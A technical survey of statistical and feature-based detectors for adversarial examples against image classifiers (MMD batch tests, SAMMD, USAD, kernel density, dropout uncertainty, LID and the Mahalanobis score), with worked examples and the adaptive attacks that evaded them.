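Statisticians call a test consistent if its detection rate approaches 100% as the sample grows, whatever the difference between the distributions. Consistency doesn't limit how large the sample has to be. With a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, it takes about 20,000 flips to detect a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, and about 80,000 to detect one that lands heads 50.5% of the time. Grosse and colleagues recognised that consistency was not enough, and ran experiments to test whether a small number of examples is sufficient to detect existing attacks.

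### Maximum mean discrepancy

They measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Like the one-class support vector machine, it relies on a kernel $k(a, b)$ that measures the similarity of two inputs. The Gaussian kernel is

$$k(a, b) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a - b \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. If $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from a distribution $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from $Q$, then

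$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \mathbb E[k(x, x')] + \mathbb E[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb E[k(x, y)]$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each distribution, and the last is the average similarity between them. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, any difference between $P$ and $Q$ makes the MMD positive.

The name comes from another way to read the formula. The kernel implicitly turns each input into a point in a space with very many dimensions, and the MMD is the distance between the average points of $P$ and $Q$.

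### A permutation test on eight numbers

Suppose each image is a single number, the reference images are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the test batch is 5, 6, 7 and 8. With a bandwidth of 1, numbers one apart have a similarity of 0.61, two apart 0.14 and three apart 0.01. Averaged over all pairs, including each number paired with itself, the similarity is 0.513 within each set and 0.057 between the sets. The estimate of MMD² is therefore 0.513 + 0.513 − 2 × 0.057, or about 0.91.

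To judge whether 0.91 is large, a tester needs to know what values occur when there is no difference. A permutation test pools the eight numbers and computes the statistic for each of the 70 ways to divide them into two sets of four. Dividing them into odd and even numbers, for example, gives 0.06. Only the original division and the same division with the sets swapped reach 0.91. The p-value is the share of divisions whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one, which is 2/70, or 0.029. At the usual 5% level, the test rejects the hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution.

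If the batch came from the same distribution as the reference images, all 70 divisions would be equally likely, and a p-value of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds for any distribution and any kernel. A badly chosen kernel lowers the detection rate but does not cause extra false alarms.

The example also shows why very small batches cannot work. Three numbers in each set allow only 20 divisions, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10, and the test can never raise an alarm at the 5% level. Real batches have far too many divisions to list, so the tester draws $R$ of them at random, counts the number $b$ with a statistic at least as large as the observed one, and computes the p-value as $(1 + b)/(R + 1)$.

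### Fifty examples were usually enough

Grosse and colleagues applied a Gaussian kernel directly to the inputs and repeated each test 200 times on randomly chosen batches. They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size only if all 200 tests rejected the null hypothesis. Batches of normal data passed about 95% of the time, as expected at the 5% significance level.

Besides MNIST, they used two datasets without images. DREBIN contains 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. They described each app with 955 yes-or-no features. MicroRNA contains five measurements from each of 3,966 blood serum samples, about a third of them from people with breast cancer. The table shows how many adversarial examples the test needed for confident detection.

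| Attack | MNIST | DREBIN | MicroRNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| JSMA | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Attack on a linear support vector machine | 10 | 10 | Not tested |
| Attack on a decision tree | Not detected with 500 | 50 | 50 |

On MNIST, the attacks that changed the images most were the easiest to detect. The MMD between two sets of normal digits was 0.105. The fast gradient sign method changed every pixel by 0.275, which is easy to see, and raised the average MMD to 0.603. JSMA changed about 20 pixels per image and raised the MMD only to 0.14, while the attack on the decision tree changed about one pixel and left it at 0.10.

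Two of the DREBIN results are weak evidence. An app either has a feature or lacks it, but the fast gradient sign method and the attack on the support vector machine produce fractional values. A defender could catch these values without any statistics, as the paper acknowledges.

Testing each class separately sometimes reduced the number of examples needed, for instance from 50 to 10 for the fast gradient sign method on DREBIN and MicroRNA.

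A batch test cannot show which inputs are adversarial. Grosse and colleagues compared it to an intrusion detection system that reports malicious activity without identifying the specific intrusion, and conceded that this limitation may be unacceptable where security is critical. The defender must also wait until enough adversarial inputs have arrived, and by then the classifier may already have acted on them.

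### The re-test with a stronger attack

Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own attack and the same approximation of the MMD. The test correctly accepted batches of natural images, but it also accepted batches of 100 adversarial MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10 it failed to detect the attack even with 10,000 images, the entire test set. They had not designed the attack to evade the test. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples.

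As with the detector based on principal components, the size of the changes probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.275 gives an L2 distortion of up to 7.7, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average of 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10. Judging by the pixel variances of CIFAR-10, the L2 distance between two random photographs is typically about 19. Altering one photograph by 0.169 changes that distance by less than 1%, so a Gaussian kernel on pixels gives almost the same similarity as before. The test has to detect this tiny shift among large natural differences between photographs.

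Grosse and colleagues accepted in a footnote that optimisation-based attacks defeat their approach, and noted that these attacks take more computation.

### Repairing the test

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, confirmed that the Gaussian-kernel test fails on CIFAR-10, but attributed the failure to three faults in how earlier researchers had used the MMD: a weak kernel, no attempt to maximise the detection rate, and an assumption that adversarial images are independent of one another.

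A Gaussian kernel on pixels treats every direction of change alike, although an attack matters only because of its effect on the classifier. Gao and colleagues found that the hidden features of natural and adversarial images differed most in the last layers of the network. Their test, semantic-aware MMD (SAMMD), therefore uses a kernel that combines two measures of similarity between images, one from those layers and one from a separately trained network.

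For large batches, the detection rate, which statisticians call the power of the test, depends mainly on the ratio

$$J = \frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma_{H_1}}$$

where $\sigma_{H_1}$ measures how much the estimate of MMD² varies from one adversarial batch to another. A kernel that doubles MMD² but triples this variation makes the test worse. Gao and colleagues trained their kernel to maximise the ratio on one part of the data and ran the test on the rest.

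Choosing the best bandwidth for a Gaussian kernel was not enough for reliable detection on CIFAR-10. A kernel based on a trained network did much better. Adding the classifier's hidden features raised the detection rate further, except at the smallest distortion, 8/255 per value, where the trained kernel without them was slightly better. SAMMD's false positive rate was 5.3% on SVHN and 4.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, close to the intended 5%. Two other versions, which applied the MMD to features from single-image detectors, raised far too many false alarms to be usable.

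This improvement depends on training the kernel with adversarial images before the test. The experiments used 500 adversarial and 500 natural images for this training. A defender who has only one suspicious batch must divide it between training and testing.

The argument about dependence is less convincing. Gao and colleagues argue that adversarial images are dependent because an attack can turn two very similar originals into the same image. But if the originals are independent and the attack applies one fixed procedure to each separately, the results are also independent, even if they sometimes coincide, as two dice can show the same number. The paper reports that a measure of dependence rose from 2.22 × 10⁻⁵ for natural images to 2.59 × 10⁻⁵ at the largest distortion. That measure was already above zero for independent natural images, so the increase may reflect something else, such as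 a wider spread of images.

Adversarial images in a batch could be dependent if an attacker optimised them together or altered the same photograph many times. To allow for this, Gao and colleagues replaced the permutation test with a wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the statistic by correlated random numbers instead of shuffling the images. The false positive rate is the share of clean batches wrongly flagged, so dependence among clean images, such as consecutive video frames, could raise it, but dependence among adversarial images cannot.

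These results are consistent with the 2017 re-test. Carlini and Wagner had ruled out statistical tests "without significant modification", and SAMMD modifies the test substantially. The distortions were also larger. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distortion of 1.7, about ten times the average in the re-test.

Gao and colleagues also describe a situation that naturally suits a batch test. A company hires several people to collect and label data, and a competitor pays some of them to slip in adversarial images. Each contributor supplies a whole batch, so the company can test the batches to decide which contributors to trust.

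### Measuring spread and sensitivity to noise

Monitoring live traffic requires smaller batches. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that an MMD test on hidden features detected about 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. The paper attributed the decline to the MMD's reliance on average points. An attack may change the spread of the hidden features while leaving their average almost unchanged. In the paper's experiments, adversarial batches had clearly higher variance than clean ones, but the MMD values of the two overlapped heavily. The MMD with a Gaussian kernel also responds to a change in spread, but may need many images to detect it.

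Their method, USAD (Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection), combines two statistics. Variance discrepancy compares the spread of the classifier's hidden features in the two sets. For a set $Z$ of feature lists, the spread is

$$V(Z) = \operatorname{avg}_{i}\, k(z_i, z_i) - \operatorname{avg}_{i \ne j}\, k(z_i, z_j)$$

With a Gaussian kernel, the first term is always 1, so $V$ is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of different images. For a reference set $X$ and a batch $Y$, the statistic is $(V(X) - V(Y))^2$.

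Suppose a single hidden feature has values of 1, 2 and 3 for the clean images and 0, 2 and 4 for the batch. Both sets average 2, so a test that compared only the ordinary averages would show no difference. But with a bandwidth of 1, the average similarity is 0.45 in the clean set and 0.09 in the batch, so the spreads are 0.55 and 0.91 and the variance discrepancy is 0.13.

Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy measures how the hidden features react to noise. The detector makes 200 noisy copies of each image, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 to the pixels, and computes the covariance matrix of the copies' features:

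$$\Sigma_x = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(f(x + \delta_k) - \bar f_x\big)\big(f(x + \delta_k) - \bar f_x\big)^{\mathsf T}$$

Here $K$ is the number of copies, $\delta_k$ is the noise added to copy $k$, $f$ gives the hidden features and $\bar f_x$ is their average over the copies. Large entries mean the features change a lot under slight noise. Zhou and colleagues expect adversarial images to behave this way because an attack usually moves an image just past the boundary between two classes, where the classifier is less stable. The detector then computes the MMD between the covariance matrices of the reference images and those of the batch.

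USAD combines the two statistics into a vector $T$ and computes $T^{\mathsf T} \hat\Sigma^{-1} T$, where $\hat\Sigma$ is their covariance in clean data. For uncorrelated statistics, this means dividing each by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them. The formula also accounts for any correlation, so it doesn't count the same evidence twice. A permutation test then sets the threshold.

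### Small batches and evasive attacks

The table shows detection rates for a CIFAR-10 network at a distortion of 4/255 and a 5% false positive rate. The static attack is projected gradient descent. The adaptive attack is a version of it that has full access to the detector and is also optimized to keep the detector's statistic low.

| Test | Static, batch of 10 | Static, batch of 50 | Adaptive, batch of 10 | Adaptive, batch of 50 |
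|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29% | 83% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Noise covariance alone | 49% | 100% | 39% | 91% |
| Variance alone | 100% | 100% | 19% | 61% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |

Variance alone detected the static attack perfectly with only ten images, but its detection rate dropped to 19% once the attacker took it into account. An attacker can therefore largely suppress the unusual spread that ordinary attacks produce, much like the grey border pixels on MNIST. The response to noise was harder to disguise because, according to Zhou and colleagues, an attacker struggles to make the features stable while still fooling the classifier. USAD detected 99.8% of adaptive batches of 20, so larger batches offset most of the attacker's gains.

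However, the adaptive attack was fairly simple. It took five steps and had no adjustable weight to balance fooling the classifier against evading the detector. A redesigned attack might do much better, as one did against one of the detectors Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017.

The perfect results also depend on the network. Against the same static attack on a wider CIFAR-10 network, variance detected only 32% of batches of 50, noise covariance detected 94%, and the two combined detected 96%. Combining the statistics therefore helps even when the attacker does not adapt, because which statistic works better varies from case to case.

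Smaller distortions are still hard to detect. A change of 1/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 distortion of about 0.22, close to the 0.169 that defeated the original test in 2017. With changes of 1/255, USAD detected between 22% and 81% of batches of 50, depending on the attack. At 2/255, it detected at least 84% for every attack.

### Mixed batches

An attacker can mix adversarial images with clean ones in the same batch. Zhou and colleagues did this with batches of 50, again at a distortion of 4/255, and measured how often each test raised an alarm.

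| Adversarial share of the batch | SAMMD | Noise covariance | Variance | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 34% | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 20% | 14% | 100% | 90% |
| 20% | 5% | 7% | 78% | 35% |
| 0% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 4% |

When ten of the 50 images in a batch were adversarial, SAMMD did no better than chance. USAD raised an alarm for about one batch in three, less than half as often as variance alone, because the noise statistic contributed almost nothing. Variance alone is therefore more sensitive when only some of the images are adversarial, but USAD is much more robust to an attacker who knows the test.

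If 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial and the inputs arrive in random order, about 95% of batches of 50 contain no adversarial images, and nearly all the others contain only one. The table has no results for batches with fewer than ten adversarial images, but the trend suggests that a test on 50 images would miss almost all such attacks. Zhou and colleagues note that small adversarial shares require much larger batches, and that the alarm rate falls to the false positive rate as the share approaches zero. Batch tests are better suited to a burst of attacks or a source that sends mostly adversarial images.

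After an alarm, USAD can help find the images responsible, because both statistics can be written as a sum of contributions from individual images. An operator can inspect the images with the largest contributions first, but the false positive guarantee applies only to the batch. Zhou and colleagues suggest passing flagged batches to a detector that judges each image separately, such as a detector based on a diffusion model.

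### Alarms caused by harmless changes

At a 5% false positive rate, one million clean images in batches of 50 would trigger about 1,000 false alarms. An operator can choose a lower rate, but the test then needs more random permutations. The USAD experiments used 100, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/101. A false positive rate of 0.1% would require at least 999 permutations.

The guarantee covers only clean images from the same distribution as the reference set. A two-sample test can flag any difference that its statistic measures, whether or not an attacker caused it, so a batch from a camera with a dirty lens could look more suspicious than an attack. In 2017, Grosse and colleagues found that blurring MNIST digits raised the MMD to 1.021, well above the 0.603 of the fast gradient sign method.

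USAD's statistics are more closely tied to known effects of attacks, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless shift can set off the test if it changes the spread of the features or their response to noise. They examined one such shift, and its batches remained highly separable from adversarial ones. An operator could therefore collect examples of harmless shifts and set a threshold between them and known attacks. The permutation test compares each batch only with the reference set, so it does not separate harmless shifts from attacks. The reference images have to match the conditions in which the classifier is used, and the operator has to replace them when a new camera, season or group of users changes the normal inputs.

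## Density and uncertainty inside the classifier

Batch tests for adversarial images worked much better on a classifier's hidden features than on pixels. The same features can also help judge one image at a time. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues proposed two such detectors in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017). One estimates how densely training images surround the input in the last hidden layer. The other measures how much the prediction varies when random parts of the network are switched off. Carlini and Wagner evaded both in 2017, along with eight other detectors, but these two held up better than most. Two later scores, local intrinsic dimensionality and the Mahalanobis distance, use hidden features in a similar way.

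### Why the last hidden layer

Feinman and colleagues assumed that an attack pushes an image off the manifold of natural images. In pixel space, that manifold is too curved and has too many dimensions for a simple density estimate to fit. Deeper layers of a trained network tend to straighten it, and the last hidden layer usually has far fewer values than the image has pixels. The network computes the logits directly from this layer, so an attack can't change the predicted class without changing its values.

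Using the classifier's features also lets the detector compare an image with its predicted class. If an altered picture of a dog is classified as a cat, the detector checks whether the picture's features resemble those of real cats. Feinman and colleagues followed several MNIST digits through an iterative attack. Density under the original class fell while density under the wrong class rose, and they usually crossed near the step where the prediction changed. The researchers expected the altered image to move towards the wrong class without quite reaching it.

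They recognised that density alone might not be enough, because an adversarial image could end up very close to the training images of the wrong class, where its density would look normal. They therefore added a second score, the network's uncertainty, which may still reveal the image if it is also near the boundary between two classes.

### The density score

Let $\phi(x)$ be the last hidden features of an image $x$, $t$ its predicted class and $X_t$ the training images of that class. The density score is

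$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(s) \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

and a low value is suspicious. The formula printed in the 2017 re-evaluation omits the minus sign, without which the score would rise with distance from the training images.

Suppose the network has a single hidden feature, its values for three training images of cats are 1, 2 and 3, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ is 1. An image classified as a cat with a value of 2 scores 0.58. One with a value of 5 scores 0.006, so a threshold of 0.1 would flag it, even if 5 is an ordinary value for a dog.

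### The dropout score

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen hidden units to zero at each step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. Feinman and colleagues left it on and ran each image through the network 50 times. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani had shown that the variation between such runs approximates the uncertainty of a Bayesian model. If $p_{i,c}$ is the probability of class $c$ in run $i$, $\bar p_c$ is its average over the runs and $T$ is the number of runs, the score is

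$$U(x) = \sum_{c} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \big(p_{i,c} - \bar p_c\big)^2$$

This is the variance of each class probability across the runs, summed over the classes. With two classes and four runs, an image whose probability of being a cat is 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 scores 0.005. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, the score is 0.185. Carlini and Wagner used a threshold of 0.02 on MNIST, which would accept the first image and flag the second.

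### The original results

Feinman and colleagues combined the two scores with logistic regression, trained on normal, noisy and adversarial images. The noisy images had random changes as large as the adversarial ones, so the detector could not succeed just by detecting that an image had been altered. The table shows the detector's AUROC. One version of the iterative attack stopped as soon as the classifier misclassified the image, and the other continued well past that point.

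| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.906 | 0.722 | 0.890 |
| Iterative, stopped early | 0.972 | 0.811 | 0.821 |
| Iterative, continued | 0.821 | 0.954 | 0.999 |
| JSMA | 0.981 | 0.915 | 0.913 |
| Carlini–Wagner (L0) | 0.979 | 0.922 | 0.928 |
| All attacks | 0.926 | 0.855 | 0.902 |

The continued attack on CIFAR-10 shows why the density and uncertainty scores complement each other. Only 4% of the attacked images had higher uncertainty than the originals, because the attacked images lay far beyond the class boundary, where random changes to the network rarely changed its prediction. But 98.8% of the attacked images had lower density than the originals.

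### Density under a stronger attack

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that 80% of adversarial images had a higher density score than their originals. A detector that flags low densities would therefore tend to reject the originals. This is almost the reverse of the first study, in which 92.4% of Carlini–Wagner images had a lower density than their originals.

The two studies used different versions of the attack. Feinman and colleagues used the L0 version, which changes a few pixels by large amounts, and its average L2 distortion on CIFAR-10 was 2.70. The L2 version in the re-evaluation averaged 0.169, about one sixteenth as much. The classifiers also differed, with accuracies of 82.6% and 91.5%. Whatever caused the results to differ, an adversarial example need not have a low density among the training images of the wrong class.

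The detector worked against the static attack on MNIST. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner searched for digits that fooled the classifier and also had a density above the median for training images. They succeeded, but the average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people could begin to notice the changes. The attack succeeded with the same distortion when the attacker had no access to the defender's training data and estimated the density from a separate 5% of the data.

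They suggested that the detector works on MNIST because it resembles a nearest-neighbour classifier built on the network's features. Earlier work had found that classifiers based on similar kernels resist attacks on MNIST fairly well. That resistance did not carry over to CIFAR-10.

### Why dropout was "not completely broken"

The dropout detector caught 75% of static Carlini–Wagner attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The first adaptive attack did badly because the uncertainty score is computed from probabilities that can vary by several orders of magnitude, which made it hard to balance evading the detector against keeping the changes small. Carlini and Wagner then looked for images that many randomly thinned copies of the network would all assign to the same wrong class, because uncertainty is low when the copies agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

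The average distortion rose to 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10. The paper describes the CIFAR-10 increase as about fivefold, but 1.1 is 6.5 times the baseline of 0.169 it gives elsewhere. A distortion of 1.1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each color value by about five steps on the 256-level scale, and the altered images still looked normal.

Carlini and Wagner nevertheless called dropout the only defence they had tested that was "not completely broken". Even an attacker who knows every weight in the network cannot know which units will be switched off for the next image, so the attack has to work on almost any random version of the network. This is about as hard as making an image that transfers to a network the attacker has never seen, which on CIFAR-10 takes about four times the usual distortion.

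The defended network was still vulnerable to adversarial examples that transferred from another network. On MNIST, images made against a separately trained copy fooled it 90% of the time, and 98% of the time with 15% more distortion. A randomised detector might catch adversarial examples if someone found a way to stop them from transferring. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner considered this the most promising direction for future work.

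### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argued that density can miss differences in how a point's neighbours are arranged. In their example, a normal and an adversarial point had the same number of neighbours within a fixed radius, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, was 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

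Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. The growth rate therefore reveals the dimension. For real data, the share of points within distance $r$ of the input, $F(r)$, takes the place of volume, and the definition becomes

$$\mathrm{LID} = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{r\, F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

In practice, the detector estimates it from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

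$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln (r_k / r_i)}$$

If the four nearest neighbours of an image are at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is 1.7. If the distances are 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8, their average is still 2.5, but the estimate is 8.5. The second image has a gap around it and then several neighbours at almost the same distance, as expected in a space of many dimensions.

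Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to have a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because an attack can change every pixel independently, while natural images vary in far fewer ways. An altered image is also likely to have neighbours from more than one class, which together span more dimensions than a single class does.

Their detector computes each image's local intrinsic dimensionality in every layer, usually from its 20 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 normal images, and combines the results with logistic regression. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.989, compared with 0.938 for density and dropout combined. Against the fast gradient sign method, the figures were 0.824 and 0.704. When trained only on fast-gradient-sign images, the detector still reached 0.933 against the Carlini–Wagner attack.

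### A failed adaptive attack

Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack designed to lower the LID while fooling the classifier. When the detector used only the logits, the attack failed for 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images, 97.2% of SVHN images and every MNIST image. When the detector used all layers, the attack always failed. They concluded that adding LID to the attacker's goal did not make detection harder.

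Athalye and colleagues concluded the opposite. The attack had no limit on distortion, so its failure suggested that the search had got stuck. The LID depends on which images are the nearest neighbours, and these change as the attack alters the image. The gradient only shows how to change the distances to the current neighbours, so it can be a poor guide to how the image should change.

They didn't need to solve this problem because a static attack was enough. An ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack stops when the wrong class's logit is slightly higher than the right one's, but an attacker can also require a large gap. These high-confidence attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2% without changing any pixel value by more than 0.015. The LID detector accepted 97% of the attack images, nearly the same as the 98% of unaltered images it accepted. Ma and colleagues had told them that LID was a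 way to study adversarial examples and not intended as a defence. The LID paper had also left different levels of attack confidence for future work.

In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested whether training the detector on high-confidence images would repair it. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack and the elastic-net attack, which is also designed to keep the sum of all pixel changes small. The table shows detection rates on CIFAR-10 when the training and test images came from the same attack with the same required lead.

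| Required lead in the logits | Carlini–Wagner | Elastic-net |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 43% |
| 10 | 65% | 60% |
| 20 | 43% | 47% |
| 30 | 43% | 44% |
| 40 | 40% | 41% |

Training on a mixture of all five levels brought every detection rate below 45%. Lu and colleagues don't give the corresponding false positive rates, but the AUROC for the Carlini–Wagner attack also fell, from 0.99 to 0.83. A high LID seems to be a by-product of attacks that stop just past the decision boundary.

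The detector also performed poorly on images made for a different network. On MNIST, Carlini–Wagner images with the largest lead reduced the target classifier's accuracy to 5%, and the detector caught 36% of them. On CIFAR-10, it caught 18%, but the low detection rate matters less there because the classifier still labelled 84% of the images correctly.

### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, wanted one score for both anomalous and adversarial inputs. They modelled the hidden features of each class as a Gaussian with its own mean $\hat\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ shared by all classes:

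$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} \big(f(x_i) - \hat\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i) - \hat\mu_c\big)^{\mathsf T}$$

Here $f$ gives the hidden features, $y_i$ is the label of training image $x_i$ and $N$ is the number of training images. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$M(x) = \min_c \big(f(x) - \hat\mu_c\big)^{\mathsf T} \hat\Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x) - \hat\mu_c\big)$$

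A high value is suspicious in this form. (Lee and colleagues reverse the sign.)

The inverse covariance gives more weight to differences in directions where the features vary little, as whitening does in Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector.

The Gaussian assumption has some theoretical appeal because if the classes are Gaussians with a shared covariance, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the form of a softmax. The reverse does not follow, since a softmax classifier can work well on features that are not Gaussian. But Lee and colleagues found that assigning each CIFAR-10 image to the class with the nearest mean was 94.1% accurate, slightly better than the original softmax at 93.6%. The simple model therefore captures most of the information needed to classify the images, at least on this dataset.

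Before measuring the distance, the full detector changes the image slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class, which tends to reduce the distance more for normal images than for anomalous ones. It also computes a score $M_\ell$ at several layers and combines them as $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell$, with weights $\alpha_\ell$ from logistic regression. When a CIFAR-10 network was given images of house numbers, the last layer's score alone detected 55% of them at a false positive rate of 5%. Using several layers raised this to 91%, and adding the change to the image raised it to 96%.

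### The record on anomalies

The refinements need example data for tuning. In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 images from the same source as the test anomalies. They also tried tuning on fast-gradient-sign images, which requires no examples of the anomalies. The table shows detection rates at a 5% false positive rate for a 34-layer residual network. ODIN is an earlier method that rescales the logits and slightly changes the image to raise the classifier's confidence. LSUN is a set of photographs of scenes.

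| Training data | Anomalies | Low confidence | ODIN, tuned on anomalies | Mahalanobis, tuned on anomalies | Mahalanobis, tuned on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 33% | 87% | 96% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 45% | 74% | 99% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20% | 63% | 92% | 42% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 19% | 46% | 91% | 57% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 78% | 80% | 98% | 94% |

The Mahalanobis score beat low confidence in every case, but some of the best figures depended on having examples of the anomalies. Lee and colleagues wrote that their detector outperformed ODIN even without such examples. However, it scored lower than ODIN on house numbers, with 76% against 87% in one case and 42% against 63% in the other.

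Later work cast doubt on the explanation for these results, though not on the results themselves. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) tested a version that ignores the class labels and fits one Gaussian to all the training data. Its AUROC was close to the original's, so modelling each class separately may contribute little. The relative Mahalanobis score takes the distance to the nearest class and subtracts the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the data, much as a log-likelihood ratio subtracts the log-likelihood under a background model.

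The score is still used to detect anomalies. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026), it detected 70% of images of house numbers at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 53% for low confidence.

An attacker can interfere with anomaly detection too. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) describes attacks that make anomalies look normal and normal images look anomalous, including one aimed at the Mahalanobis score. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives the example of a photograph of a crab that a strong detector scored as clearly normal, then as clearly anomalous after a very small change. An attacker could use such changes to make a system reject legitimate inputs.

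### The record on attacks

Lee and colleagues also compared the score with earlier detectors on adversarial images. The table shows the AUROC for the same type of network trained on CIFAR-10. The DeepFool attack looks for the nearest class boundary. The detector in the first row combines kernel density with the classifier's ordinary confidence, without dropout.

| Detector | Fast gradient sign | Iterative | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | Carlini–Wagner, trained only on fast gradient sign |
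|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and confidence | 0.812 | 0.823 | 0.811 | 0.559 | 0.563 |
| LID | 0.997 | 0.963 | 0.885 | 0.822 | 0.775 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.958 | 0.939 |

(The paper's introduction presents the 0.958 as a detection rate of 95.8% at a 5% false positive rate, but the results table lists it as an AUROC.)

These were all static attacks. For their adaptive test, Lee and colleagues created images with the smallest possible Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class. These images looked like random noise, but the classifier assigned them to that class. Lee and colleagues concluded that their detector was robust because it could still distinguish the images from CIFAR-10 photographs better than the other methods could. But images that look like noise are already anomalous, and the test did not cover the usual threat, in which someone slightly alters a real photograph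 while keeping its distance normal.

Other researchers did test adaptive attacks. *Learning To Characterize Adversarial Subspaces* (2019) reports that these attacks fooled LID up to 72% of the time and a detector labelled MDA, apparently the Mahalanobis one, up to 80% of the time. It attributes this to both scores being differentiable, which lets an attacker follow their gradients. However, LID's history shows that a score can be hard to optimise and still be easy to evade. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) cites another study that evaded the Mahalanobis detector with full knowledge of it. The 2020 paper instead attributes the failure to overlap between the hidden features of adversarial and normal images, which would mean that distance alone can't separate them.

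Borji tested the Mahalanobis score on an unusual attack that changes an image so heavily that people no longer recognise it, while the classifier still gives it the original, correct label. In a small pilot, five people recognised only about 8% of the most heavily altered CIFAR-10 images. The classifier's confidence stayed at almost 100%, so a low-confidence test flagged none of these images, but the Mahalanobis detector flagged them all. When the attacker also tried to keep the Mahalanobis distance small, the detection rate fell from 100% to 0%, and the classifier still kept its label at least 99% of the time. The same images evaded a second detector fitted to different data, so the attacker did not need the exact means and covariance.

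This result shows how easily an attacker can control the score, but not how hard it would be to evade the detector in an ordinary attack. The images had an L2 distortion of about 12, with no upper limit, and the attacker did not have to change the label. When the attacker used standard projected gradient descent and did not try to evade the detector, it caught 98% of images at a 5% false positive rate. Its detection rate on the heavily altered images also depended on the network. On a small vision transformer, it caught only 43–50% of them even before the attacker adapted.

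### Robust covariance estimates and other work in 2026

In July 2026, Zhang, Hu and colleagues extended the Mahalanobis score to machine-written text, false statements by language models and watermarks, as well as adversarial examples, in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*. They also changed how the detector estimates what is normal. Lee's method computes one covariance matrix for all classes from all the training data, so a few corrupted examples can distort it. For example, if nine readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a tenth is 100 by mistake, the overall mean becomes 10 and the standard deviation about 30. A reading of 40 then looks ordinary because it is only about one standard deviation above the mean.

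Zhang and colleagues instead use the minimum covariance determinant, which bases the estimate on the most compact subset of examples. Leaving out the stray reading puts 40 at 40 standard deviations from the mean. A second version discards individual feature values instead of whole examples. Both versions let each class have its own covariance while sharing information between classes.

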